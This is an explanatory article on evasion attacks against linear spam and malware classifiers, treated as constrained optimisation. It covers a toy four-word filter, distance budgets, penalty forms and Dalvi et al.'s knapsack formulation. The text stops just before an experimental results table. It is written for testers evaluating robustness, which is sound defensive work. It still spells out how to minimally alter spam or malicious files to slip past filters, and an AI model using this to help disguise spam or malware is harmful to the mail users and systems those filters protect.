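# Evasion attacks as constrained optimisation: lowering a linear classifier's score within a distance budget

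## Linear classifiers, spam filters and evasion at test time

In an evasion attack, someone alters a malicious input, such as a spam email or an infected PDF file, so that a trained classifier labels it legitimate. The attacker changes only the input, not the classifier. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates research on these attacks to 2004, when two groups of researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could trick a linear filter while leaving the message readable. Linear filters remain a good place to start because a person can work out the strongest attack on one exactly, by hand.

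### A four-word filter

Before an email reaches the classifier, software turns it into a feature vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each property the designer chose to record. In text filters the properties are mostly words, and each entry records either how many times a word occurs or just whether it occurs (1 or 0), so the order of the words is lost. In an example from NYU's course notes *Linear Separators*, the sentence "A rose is a rose is a rose" becomes 3 for "a", 3 for "rose" and 2 for "is" if words are counted, or 1 for each of the three if only their presence is recorded.

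A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

g(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The score g(x) means "malicious" if it is 0 or more and "legitimate" if it is below 0. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) uses the same convention. Textbooks often compare w·x with a threshold instead, which is the same rule with the constant moved to the other side of the inequality and its sign flipped. The inputs that score exactly 0 form a line when there are two features, and a hyperplane, the flat equivalent of a line in higher dimensions, when there are more. Malicious verdicts lie on one side of this boundary and legitimate ones on the other.

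A toy filter shows the arithmetic. It records the presence of four words, "prize", "click", "meeting" and "regards", in that order. The weights are (4, 2, −2, −1) and b = −1. A spam message x0 that contains "prize" and "click" has the vector (1, 1, 0, 0), and its score is

g(x0) = 4·1 + 2·1 − 2·0 − 1·0 − 1 = 5

so the filter blocks it. An empty message has only the constant to go on, scores −1 and passes. A few more cases:

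| Words in the message | Vector | Sum | Score | Filter's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| prize, click | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 4 + 2 − 1 | 5 | block |
| none | (0, 0, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 | accept |
| click | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 − 1 | 1 | block |
| click, meeting | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 − 2 − 1 | −1 | accept |
| click, regards | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 − 1 − 1 | 0 | block |
| prize, meeting, regards | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 − 2 − 1 − 1 | 0 | block |

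If a colleague wrote the message with "click" and "regards", blocking it produces a false positive, a legitimate input that the classifier treats as malicious. A false negative is a malicious input that the classifier accepts. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that the classifier blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of malicious inputs that it accepts.

Changing the constant b improves one rate and worsens the other. Lowering it to −2 would let the colleague's message through, but also a spam message with the words in the table's last row, since both would score −1. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) treats losing a legitimate email as much more harmful than receiving a spam message, so it judges spam filters only at settings that block at most 10% of legitimate mail.

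### Where the weights come from

In practice, a learning algorithm computes the weights from emails already labelled "spam" or "legitimate". Three common algorithms all produce a linear score but compute its weights in different ways.

Naive Bayes starts from probabilities. It estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and assumes that, within each class, the words occur independently of one another (this is the naive part). It then multiplies the probabilities together and picks the class with the larger product. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the two products turns the multiplication into a sum:

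log [P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ xᵢ · log [P(word i | spam) / P(word i | legitimate)]

Stanford NLP's *Linear versus nonlinear classifiers*, a textbook section, shows that a naive Bayes spam filter is a linear classifier. Here xᵢ is the number of times word i occurs in the message, and the word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in spam to its probability in legitimate mail. The constant depends on how common spam is overall. The score is the log-odds that the message is spam, so a score of 0 means even odds.

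With presence-or-absence features there is a small complication, because a missing word is evidence too. If word i occurs in a fraction pᵢ of spam and qᵢ of legitimate mail, its presence adds log(pᵢ/qᵢ) to the log-odds and its absence adds log((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ)). Put all the absence terms into the constant, and the weight becomes the difference between the two:

wᵢ = log(pᵢ/qᵢ) − log((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ))

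If a word occurs in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, its presence adds about 3.0 to the score (using natural logarithms) and its absence adds about −0.2, so its weight is about 3.2. The same derivation appears in the NYU notes with features coded as 1 and −1, which changes the numbers but keeps the score linear.

Logistic regression assumes a linear score. It converts the score into a probability of spam with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))), and training looks for the weights that make the training labels as probable as possible. The probability is one half when g(x) = 0 and rises with g(x), so any threshold on the probability is also a threshold on the score. A lecture from UMass gives a spam example with three counted features: "nigerian" with weight −1, "prince" with weight −1 and the phrase "nigerian prince" with weight 4. Ignoring any constant, a message with the phrase once scores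 −1 − 1 + 4 = 2. These features are linked, because an attacker cannot add the phrase without adding both words.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) chooses the hyperplane that separates spam from legitimate mail in the training data with the largest margin, which is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest training email. If no hyperplane separates the two classes, a variant allows some margin violations but penalises them. The sign of a new email's score shows which side of the hyperplane it falls on. Some SVMs have curved boundaries, and their scores are not linear.

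Adding a single word to a document can change a linear classifier's decision. The Stanford NLP textbook lists trained weights for a classifier that picks out news stories about interest rates, with a threshold of 0. The document "rate discount dlrs world" scores 0.67 + 0.46 − 0.71 − 0.35 = 0.07, just enough to count as an interest-rate story. The word "sees" has a weight of −0.33, so adding it lowers the score to −0.26, below the threshold.

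### Measuring a change

Evasion would be trivial if the attacker could send anything, since the toy filter accepts an empty message. But a spammer wants to deliver something close to the original, so an analysis needs a distance d(x, x0) between the altered input x and the original x0. Nearly all the literature uses one or more of four distances.

In a version of the toy filter that counts words, a spammer deletes the single "click" from x0 and writes "meeting" three times. This changes (1, 1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 3, 0), a difference of (0, −1, 3, 0).

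- The ℓ0 distance is the number of features that differ: here 2.
- The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of the differences: 1 + 3 = 4.
- The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.16.
- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest single difference: 3.

With presence-or-absence features, most of the differences between these distances disappear. ℓ0 and ℓ1 both equal the number of changed words, or Hamming distance, which Biggio and colleagues used in their spam experiment. ℓ2 is the square root of that number. ℓ∞ is 1 whether one word changes or many, so it is useless for limiting how many words an attacker changes. It makes more sense for images, where an attacker can shift every pixel by a small amount.

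### Evasion and poisoning

In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training data so that the algorithm learns the wrong weights, whereas evasion alters the message and leaves the weights unchanged. A spammer who got enough "prize" emails labelled "legitimate" into the training set could lower the weight of "prize" from 4, and x0 might then pass the filter unaltered.

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) made this distinction by calling attacks that influence training "causative" and attacks that leave it alone "exploratory". Both terms are still used. The current taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, instead classifies attacks by stage, with poisoning at training time and evasion at deployment time.

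If a filter keeps learning from the mail it receives, spam written to evade it may end up in its training data. This makes evasion harder to separate from causative attacks, which manipulate training. Barreno and colleagues warned that continuous training may make causative attacks easier, and that gradual ones may be hard to detect. The analysis of evasion assumes that the filter's weights stay fixed.

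### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

Whether a filter can be evaded depends on the attacker. Biggio, Fumera and Roli describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and assume that the attacker acts rationally given all three.

**Goal.** Security researchers class evasion as an integrity violation, meaning that malicious inputs get through while the system otherwise runs normally. An attacker might instead want to make the filter unusable by causing errors of both kinds, or to extract private information from it. In evasion, the goal may be to get one particular message through or to raise the false negative rate across all spam. The optimisation problem depends on whether the attacker is content with a score barely below 0 or wants the lowest score within reach.

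The attacker may know the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights, and may see how the classifier responds to test messages. An attacker with perfect knowledge has all of this. For a linear filter, the attacker needs only the features, the weights and the threshold, and Biggio and colleagues note that the training data and the responses would add nothing.

In the limited-knowledge setting that Biggio, Corona and colleagues used for their PDF malware experiments, the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but not the weights. She collects her own data, trains a surrogate (an imitation of the target) on it and attacks the surrogate. If she can query the target, she labels her data with its outputs instead of the true labels, so that the surrogate learns to copy the target's mistakes too.

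An attacker with only query access can send inputs and see the filter's responses. How much the attacker learns depends on what the filter returns. If the toy filter returned its scores, five messages would be enough to recover it completely. The empty message scores −1, which is b. "Prize" alone scores 3, so its weight is 3 − (−1) = 4, and the attacker can find the other three words' weights the same way. If the filter returns only "block" or "accept", the attacker needs more queries, though perhaps not a prohibitive number. NIST says that, for query-based attacks in general, recent methods typically need under 1,000.

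Biggio and Roli object to the label "zero knowledge" for this last setting, and they seem right. An attacker has to know roughly what the features are to make a change that affects the classifier's score. They give the example of a malware detector that analyses what a program does when it runs. Adding code that never executes has no effect on the detector's output, however many queries the attacker sends.

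**Capability.** In an evasion attack, the attacker controls malicious inputs at test time, but not legitimate inputs or the training data. The tester must specify which features the attacker can change and by how much. In the spam experiment, the attacker could insert or obfuscate any word, up to a maximum number per email. Other applications are more restrictive. Biggio, Corona and colleagues point out that removing content from a malicious PDF is not feasible, and that adding content may change several features at once. The altered file must also remain malicious, or the attacker gains nothing when it is accepted.

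### Why testers simulate attacks before deployment

The discussion below takes the point of view of a classifier's tester, who usually has the weights and wants to know how the error rates change under attack. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't measure this, because it counts errors on a held-out part of the collected data, on the assumption that future inputs will resemble past ones. An attacker who adapts to the filter deliberately breaks that assumption.

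Biggio and colleagues trained eight spam filters, using logistic regression and a linear SVM with four vocabulary sizes each. Without an attack, the two algorithms performed very similarly at every size, so a designer looking only at the usual tests could have picked any of the eight. Under simulated attack, every filter failed completely once the attacker could change between 30 and 50 words per email, depending on the filter. This result is a worst case, because the attacker had perfect knowledge and could freely choose which words to change.

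Defenders who do not simulate attacks have to wait for real ones. Biggio and Roli recount how, in 2005, spammers began putting their text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures, and spammers then added noise to the images to defeat both. At each step the defenders were reacting to spam already in circulation. Simulating attacks before deployment can reveal some of these weaknesses while the classifier is still easy to change.

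Such tests usually assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the system, though few real attackers do. NIST says the main reason is to test the system against worst-case adversaries. Designers also can't count on secrecy. Barreno and colleagues follow standard practice in assuming that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, and they question how much a secret training set would help.

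Real attackers often use much cruder methods than optimisation. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation. Testers can therefore treat the result of an optimal attack as an upper limit on the damage, probably a pessimistic one if outsiders haven't seen the filter's weights.

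## Stating the problem: the lowest score within a budget

In their paper on evasion at test time, first presented in 2013, Biggio and colleagues turned the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability into a single optimisation problem. Given an original input x0 that the attacker wants the classifier to accept, the best attack is

x\* = arg min ĝ(x), over all x with d(x, x0) ≤ d_max

where "arg min" means the x that gives the lowest value, rather than the value itself.

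The attacker's goal determines what to minimise, since a score further below 0 means a more confident wrong answer. The function ĝ depends on the attacker's knowledge. With perfect knowledge it is the target's own score g, and with limited knowledge it is the surrogate's. The constraint represents the attacker's capability. The distance d(x, x0) measures the attacker's effort or loss, and the budget d_max is the largest distance allowed. Biggio and colleagues repeat the attack with larger budgets to simulate more pessimistic scenarios.

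Other limits on the attacker become extra constraints. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, the tester adds the box constraint 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1. If the attacker can add content but not remove it, as with PDF files, the tester requires that no feature falls below its value in x0. The feasible set is the set of inputs that satisfy the budget and all other constraints.

In the toy filter, with weights (4, 2, −2, −1) for "prize", "click", "meeting" and "regards" and b = −1, the spam message "prize, click" scores 5. Let the distance be the number of words changed. The lowest score at each budget is:

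| Budget | Best changes | Lowest score | Filter's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 5 | block |
| 1 | delete "prize" | 1 | block |
| 2 | delete "prize" and "click" | −1 | accept |
| 3 | delete both, add "meeting" | −3 | accept |
| 4 | delete both, add "meeting" and "regards" | −4 | accept |

More than one attack can be optimal. At budget 2, deleting "prize" and adding "meeting" also gives a score of −1. The spammer might prefer this attack because it keeps one of the original words, but both attacks solve the problem as stated.

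Severi and Oprea (2021), in *CY 7790, Lecture 5*, also note that the attacker in the 2013 paper has to stay within d_max but doesn't have to minimise the distance. An attacker with a budget of 4 makes all four changes, although two would have been enough.

### Why go lower than necessary

Biggio and colleagues argue that an attacker should aim as far below 0 as the budget allows, because the defender can stop an attack that barely crosses the boundary by adjusting the threshold slightly. If the toy filter's operator starts blocking every message that scores −1.5 or more, the filter will catch the two-change message, which scores −1, but the three-change message, which scores −3, will still pass.

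The operator would also lose every legitimate email that scores between −1.5 and 0, so the argument is weaker when a lot of legitimate mail scores just below the threshold.

Biggio's (2022) course slides, *Evasion Attacks / Adversarial Examples*, give another reason, which applies when the attacker doesn't know exactly where the boundary is. Suppose the attacker's surrogate has the right four weights but a constant of −1, while the target's constant is 1. Every message then scores 2 more on the target than on the surrogate. The two-change message scores −1 on the surrogate but 1 on the target, so the target blocks it. The three-change message scores −3 on the surrogate and −1 on the target, and passes both because its margin on the surrogate is larger than the 2-point error.

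### The smallest change that works

The minimum-distance attack swaps the objective and the constraint:

minimise d(x, x0), over all x with g(x) < 0

For the toy message, the answer is two changes. Spam researchers had already studied cost-minimising attacks on linear filters, and Szegedy and colleagues applied the minimum-distance form to deep neural networks in 2014. Biggio and Roli explain that Szegedy's group wanted to understand what image classifiers had learned, not to test their security, so it looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. The group expected significant changes to the object or the background, but found changes that people could hardly see.

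Papers sometimes confuse the two forms. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, define the "optimal evasion problem" as finding the nearest input with a different label. They say they follow the definition of Biggio and colleagues, but that paper fixes the distance and minimises the score. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, call the fixed-distance form "max-loss" and the nearest-input form "min-radius". The loss is the penalty that a training algorithm assigns to a wrong answer. For logistic regression, the loss on a malicious input is log(1 + e^(−g(x))), which rises as the score g(x) falls, so maximising the loss and minimising the score give the same attack.

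The two forms behave differently when evasion is impossible. Suppose the spammer can add words to the toy message but not delete them. Adding "meeting" and "regards" lowers the score from 5 to 2, and there are no other words to add, so the minimum-distance problem has no solution. The lowest-score problem still has one, because x0 itself is always feasible, and the score it gives shows how close the attacker came to evading the classifier.

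A third version has no budget and no requirement to cross the boundary. It adds the distance to the score, multiplied by a price λ:

minimise g(x) + λ·d(x, x0)

The higher λ is, the more heavily changes are penalised. Standard optimisation software handles this penalty form, a single sum, more easily than a constraint. Szegedy's group used a version of it to approximate the minimum-distance attack, replacing g with the loss on the wrong class they were targeting. Some authors attach the multiplier to the score instead of the distance, which amounts to replacing λ with 1/λ.

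### One curve for all three

Let v(d) be the lowest score the attacker can reach with budget d. For the toy message, the table above lists v(0) = 5, v(1) = 1, v(2) = −1, v(3) = −3 and v(4) = −4. The function never increases, because any change the attacker can make with a small budget is also possible with a larger one. It can stay flat, as it does once the spammer has run out of words to add.

The lowest-score attack gives the height of this curve at d_max. The minimum-distance attack gives the crossing distance, where the curve passes 0, which is 2 for the toy message. Biggio's slides show the same relationship as a trade-off curve between the size of the change and the attacker's success, where the multiplier determines which point the penalty form gives.

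For a linear score with no constraint except the budget, the curve is a straight line:

v(d) = g(x0) − d·‖w‖\*

Here ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights, which is the most that one unit of budget can move the score. Davenport, Egerstedt and Romberg (2021) define it in their Georgia Tech lecture notes as the largest value of w·v over all v of length at most 1.

If the toy example's features could take any real value, which makes no sense for words, its weights would show how the formula works. With an ℓ2 budget, the dual norm is the ordinary length of w, √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5, so v(d) = 5 − 5d and the crossing distance is 1. With an ℓ1 budget, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, 4, and the crossing distance is 5/4 = 1.25. With an ℓ∞ budget, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, 9, and the crossing distance is 5/9 ≈ 0.56. In general, the crossing distance is g(x0)/‖w‖\*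 for any malicious input that the classifier currently blocks.

At exactly that distance the score is 0, which still counts as malicious here, so the attacker must move slightly farther. Many authors avoid this technicality by counting a score of 0 as a successful evasion.

With actual words, the curve in the toy example bends, because the spammer can delete "prize" only once and then has to change words with smaller weights. The first change lowers the score by 4, the next two by 2 each and the last by 1. Limits on individual features tend to flatten the curve in this way.

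### When a price cannot replace a budget

The penalty form can replace the other two in some cases, but not in one of the simplest. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 33 Adversarial Attack*, nevertheless introduces the three as equivalent and says that they reach the same optimal value once the parameters are adjusted.

To see which, use v(d) again. An attacker who ends up spending a distance d may as well get the lowest score available at that distance, so the penalty form amounts to choosing the d that minimises v(d) + λd. For an unconstrained linear score this is

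g(x0) + d·(λ − ‖w‖\*)

which is a straight line in d. If λ is larger than ‖w‖\*, every unit of distance costs more than it gains, and the best attack is no change at all. If λ is smaller, every unit is a bargain, so the sum falls forever and has no minimum. With the toy weights and an ℓ2 distance, λ = 6 leaves the message alone and λ = 4 sends it off to infinity. At λ = 5 every distance gives the same total. No price picks out a budget of 2, or any other particular budget.

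Chan (2020) shows this himself two lectures later, in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, where he works through the ℓ1 case and finds the problem unbounded below once the multiplier on the score is large enough. The result follows from a general property of norms, which Davenport and colleagues derive. The largest value of w·x − ‖x‖ over all x is 0 if the dual norm of w is at most 1, and infinite otherwise.

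Squaring an ℓ2 distance repairs the unconstrained linear case. The attacker now minimises g(x) + (λ/2)·‖x − x0‖², and the price of an extra unit of distance rises as the change grows. Setting the gradient to zero gives w + λ(x − x0) = 0, so

x = x0 − w/λ

This is Chan's solution, except that the multiplier is on the distance. The change has length ‖w‖/λ, so a tester with a budget of d_max can set λ = ‖w‖/d_max. For the toy weights and a budget of 2, λ is 2.5 and the attack produces (−0.6, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4), which scores −5, matching the formula for v(2).

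The right λ depends on the classifier. Doubling every weight and the constant of a linear filter leaves its decisions and every crossing distance unchanged. But it also doubles ‖w‖, so the same λ produces a change twice as long. Anyone who compares two filters at equal λ is therefore probably using a different budget for each.

Limiting the features also prevents the runaway, since the attacker eventually has nothing left to change, but it doesn't give the tester full control over the budget. In the toy filter, with the number of changed words as the distance, a penalty of 3 per word makes only the deletion of "prize" worthwhile, and the filter still blocks the result. With a penalty of 1.5, the attacker makes three changes. At a penalty of exactly 2, the totals for one, two and three changes tie at 3. No penalty makes two changes strictly the best choice, even though two is the crossing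 distance, which a tester would most like to find.

Another repair is to stop rewarding the attacker for going below the threshold:

minimise max(g(x), 0) + λ·d(x, x0)

Chan presents this as the idea behind an attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed for neural networks. Neither term can be negative, so the sum can't fall below zero. For the unconstrained linear score, any λ between 0 and ‖w‖\* now leads to the boundary and no further, because moving beyond it increases the distance term without reducing the clipped score. Chan describes the clipped version as a soft form of the minimum-distance attack, but for a linear score with λ in this range, it finds the crossing distance exactly.

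When the score is not linear, the original penalty form can fail to reach the solution for some budgets, whatever the penalty weight. *Position*, a paper about constraints in deep learning (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), gives a small example: minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit. If cos(x) is the score and sin(x) is the distance, the lowest score within a budget d is v(d) = √(1 − d²), a concave curve that falls slowly at first and then steeply. With a budget of 0.5, the lowest score is about 0.87. If we instead minimise the score plus a weight times the distance, the minimum is at d = 1, twice the budget, for any weight below 1 and at d = 0 for any weight above 1. At a weight of exactly 1, the two ends tie. Penalising the squared distance doesn't help here, because the curve is still concave when plotted against d².

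Ramirez and colleagues state the general rule that a fixed penalty λ reaches only those points of the trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, the curve you would get by stretching a string tightly underneath. If the trade-off curve lies above the envelope at some budget, no value of λ reaches that point. This can easily happen in evasion when a classifier's score barely moves for small changes and then drops sharply. Suppose v(0) = 5, v(1) = 4 and v(2) = −3. A budget of 1 beats no change only if λ is at most 1, and it beats a budget of 2 only if λ is at least 7, so no λ selects a budget of 1.

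Even where a suitable penalty weight exists, finding it may take several attempts. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network that had to have at least half of its parameters equal to zero, and their search over penalty weights took seven training runs to get close to that target. An attack on one message takes far less computation than a training run, but a test set contains many messages, and the search may have to be repeated for each because each has its own curve.

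They also object that a penalty weight, unlike a constraint, doesn't specify a level that others can check. This seems a good reason to report evasion tests by budget, whatever method found the attacks. A limit of ten changed words is a claim about the attacker that a reader can dispute, whereas λ = 0.3 means very little without the classifier's weights. Their criticism doesn't apply to methods that penalise only the violation of a constraint, such as the clipped score, which is positive only while the message is still classified as malicious.

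### Any wrong class, or a particular one

Biggio and Roli extend the 2013 formulation to classifiers with more than two classes. Such a classifier computes a score fᵢ(x) for each class i and picks the class with the highest. Let k be the correct class of the original input. An attacker who would be happy with any mistake solves

minimise f_k(x) − max over l ≠ k of f_l(x)

under the same budget and box constraint as before. The maximum is the score of the strongest rival, so a result below 0 means that some other class has overtaken the correct one. With only two classes, the expression is the malicious score minus the legitimate score, which is g(x) again. (Biggio and Roli reverse the sign and maximise.)

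An attacker who wants a particular wrong class t solves

minimise max over l ≠ t of f_l(x) − f_t(x)

and succeeds only when t beats every other class. In an experiment on a robot's vision system with 28 kinds of object, Biggio and Roli altered a picture of laundry detergent until the classifier took it for a cup. Suppose that partway through such an attack the scores were 1 for detergent, 3 for sponge and 2 for cup, with everything else lower. An attacker who wanted any error could stop there. One who wanted a cup would have to continue, because sponge is still ahead by 1.

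Most papers call these attacks untargeted and targeted. Biggio and Roli prefer "error-generic" and "error-specific", because security researchers already used "targeted" for attacks aimed at particular users or samples.

Chan notes that, with linear scores, the targeted problem is easier to analyse than the untargeted one. The inputs that the classifier assigns to class t form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it. The inputs assigned to any class other than k lie outside a convex region and generally don't form one. But the untargeted problem can be split into two-class problems, one for each rival. Subtracting the strongest rival's score from f_k(x) gives the smallest of the gaps f_k(x) − f_l(x), so the tester can minimise each gap separately and keep the lowest result. Each gap is a linear score with weights w_k − w_l. With 28 objects, the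 tester solves 27 two-class problems.

### Which attack to use

Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about evasion attacks is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. In their view, small perturbations are useful for studying how sensitive a classifier is, but a security test should assume that an attacker uses the whole budget. They prefer to run the lowest-score attack at a series of budgets and plot the results as a security evaluation curve. A tester can then state the most that performance will fall if changes stay below a given size. They argue that minimum-distance attacks offer assurance only about an average amount of change.

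Liang and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that accuracy at one preset budget is often a bad measure of robustness and that the smallest successful change to each input contains richer information. Measuring this change also means the tester doesn't have to choose a budget in advance. Kantchelian and colleagues used its size to rank several kinds of classifier on handwritten digits. Classifiers that combine many decision trees were consistently the easiest to fool, despite their competitive accuracy.

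Both complaints seem to be about summarising a test in a single number. For example, suppose two filters are tested on the same four spam messages. The messages have crossing distances of 1, 1, 6 and 6 words for filter A, and 3 words each for filter B. The average is 3.5 for A and 3 for B, so A looks safer. But an attacker with a budget of 2 gets two messages past A and none past B, while an attacker with a budget of 4 gets two past A and all four past B. Neither the average nor the result at one budget is enough to compare the filters.

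The full list of crossing distances contains the same information as the curve of false negative rate against budget. If the attacker has perfect knowledge and finds exact solutions, a message can get through if and only if the budget is large enough for it to cross the boundary. The false negative rate at a given budget is the share of messages that can cross within it. So Biggio and Roli's objection about averages applies more to a common practice, reporting the average distance, than to minimum-distance attacks themselves.

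The part of Biggio and Roli's argument that still stands concerns the margin below 0. The list of crossing distances doesn't show how far below the threshold an attacker with leftover budget could push the score, which matters if the defender might move the threshold or if the attacker is working from a surrogate. Biggio and Roli cite Carlini and Wagner, who used high-confidence examples to defeat several defences that had withstood minimally perturbed ones. Biggio's later slides are more even-handed and recommend minimum-distance attacks for analysing robustness when the tester knows the classifier completely.

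For an unconstrained linear score, the choice between the lowest-score and minimum-distance problems hardly matters, because v(d) is a straight line and a tester can draw all of it from g(x0) and the crossing distance. For neural networks, testers can usually solve either problem only approximately. Liang and colleagues note that approximate lowest-score attacks can make a classifier look more robust than it is, and that approximate minimum-distance attacks give only an upper bound on the true crossing distance. Both errors overstate robustness, so switching problems doesn't remove the risk of false reassurance.

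Researchers still divide attacks in this way. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) describe evasion as a problem with two objectives, a low loss for the attacker and a small perturbation, and sort attacks into fixed-budget and minimum-norm families. They too warn that the success rate at a single budget depends heavily on the budget chosen. They therefore benchmark 102 attacks on neural networks over a range of budgets, and score each attack by how close its results across that range come to the best that any tested attack achieved.

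## What a change costs: the spam filter studies

A spammer advertising a prize draw loses more by deleting "prize" than by adding "regards" at the bottom, but counting changed words gives both edits the same weight. A limit of two changed words is therefore a poor guide to what this spammer would accept. In 2004 and 2005, two groups of researchers dealt with this by giving each change a cost and using the total cost as the distance.

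### A cost for each feature

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treat spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Changing feature i from one value to another costs the adversary Wᵢ, and the cost of altering a whole message is the sum over its features:

d(x, x0) = Σ Wᵢ(x0ᵢ, xᵢ)

The cost of a change depends on both the old value and the new one, so deleting a word can cost more than adding it. An infinite cost rules a change out. If every change costs 1, d is the number of changed words.

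The spammer also gains when the filter accepts a spam message. Let ΔU be the value to the spammer of a delivered message minus the value of a blocked one, in the same units as the costs.

The target is a naive Bayes filter, whose score is a sum of log-odds. The paper's "gap", the amount by which a message's log-odds exceed the filter's threshold, is the score g(x0). The threshold comes from the operator's gains and losses. In the experiments, the operator gains 1 for each correct decision, loses 1 for each spam message that gets through, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the experiment, for each legitimate email blocked. When that last loss is 10, blocking a message instead of accepting it improves the outcome by 2 if the message is spam and worsens it by 11 if it is legitimate. The filter should therefore block only when the odds of spam exceed 11 to 2, or 5.5 to 1. When the loss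 is 1,000, the odds must exceed 500.5 to 1.

The attacker's problem is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. For each feature i and each new value v, the variable δᵢᵥ is 1 if the attacker makes that change and 0 otherwise. If Gᵢᵥ is the amount by which the change lowers the score, the problem is

minimise Σ Wᵢ(x0ᵢ, v)·δᵢᵥ, subject to Σ Gᵢᵥ·δᵢᵥ ≥ g(x0)

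with at most one new value per feature. (Dalvi and colleagues count a score of exactly 0 as accepted.) They call the solution the "minimum cost camouflage" of the message. It is the minimum-distance attack with cost as the distance.

The attacker uses the camouflage only if it costs less than ΔU, and otherwise sends the original message unchanged. ΔU therefore works as a budget, and its size is justified because no rational spammer would spend more on disguising a message than its delivery is worth. Unlike the attacker in the lowest-score problem, this one leaves any remaining budget unused.

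### Why the cheapest evasion is a knapsack problem

Suppose that in the toy filter, changing "prize" costs 3 and changing any other word costs 1. The original message "prize, click" scores 5, and the attacker has these changes to choose from:

| Change | Drop in score | Cost | Drop per unit of cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| delete "prize" | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |
| delete "click" | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| add "meeting" | 2 | 1 | 2 |
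| add "regards" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The score has to drop by more than 5. The three low-cost changes together lower it by 5, to 0, so the filter still blocks the message. The lowest-cost evasion deletes "prize" and makes one of the two changes that lower the score by 2, for a total drop of 6 at a cost of 4.

A "greedy" method makes the changes with the largest drop in score per unit of cost first. It deletes "click", adds "meeting" and then deletes "prize", which gets the message through at a cost of 5. With a budget of 4, it fails. After the first two changes it has 2 units left, too few to delete "prize", so it adds "regards" and stops at a score of 0 with one unit unspent. A tester who relied on this method would wrongly report that the filter withstands a budget of 4.

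Finding the lowest score within a budget is a 0–1 knapsack problem, in which someone has to fill a bag with the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit, and must take each item whole or leave it. The cost of a change corresponds to an item's weight, and the drop in score to its value. Minimum cost camouflage is the reverse problem of reaching a required value at the least weight. Dalvi and colleagues point out that their version is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the input. If all the costs are equal, the problem is easy, because the attacker can make the changes with the largest drops first.

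The knapsack problem is one of the milder NP-hard problems. Dalvi and colleagues round the log-odds to whole steps and then use dynamic programming, which solves small versions of the problem first and reuses the answers. Let C(i, s) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by at least s steps using only the first i words. The attacker either leaves word i alone or changes it, so

C(i, s) = min { C(i−1, s), costᵢ + C(i−1, s − dropᵢ) }

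The cost is 0 once s is 0 or less, and infinite if some drop is still needed and no words remain. The toy filter's weights are already whole numbers, so a drop of more than 5 means at least 6:

| Words the attacker may change | s = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| prize | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | ∞ | ∞ |
| prize, click | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| prize, click, meeting | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
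| all four | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

To fill in the last cell, the attacker compares leaving "regards" alone with adding it. Leaving it alone costs 4, as the cell above shows. Adding it costs 1, and lowering the score by the remaining 5 with the other three words costs 4 more, for a total of 5. The lower cost is 4, the same answer as before.

The running time grows with the number of possible changes multiplied by the number of steps in the gap, so finer rounding gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Dalvi and colleagues also give a quick test for whether to search at all. If the best drop in score per unit of cost is smaller than the gap divided by ΔU, every evasion costs more than it is worth. In the toy filter the best ratio is 2 and the gap is 5, so a spammer who values delivery at less than 2.5 has no reason to search.

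### Twenty words against naive Bayes

Dalvi and colleagues tested the attack on two collections of email. Ling-Spam has 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Email-Data has 642 legitimate messages and 789 spam. A delivered spam message was worth 20 to the attacker, who had one of three ways to change it:

- Add words, at a cost of 1 each, so up to 20 words.
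- Add words at a cost of 0.1 per character, so up to 200 characters.
- Replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, at a cost of 1 each.

The table shows how many of Ling-Spam's 481 spam messages each filter missed when the operator's penalty for blocking a legitimate email was 10. The "aware" filter is a second classifier that Dalvi and colleagues designed to anticipate the attack.

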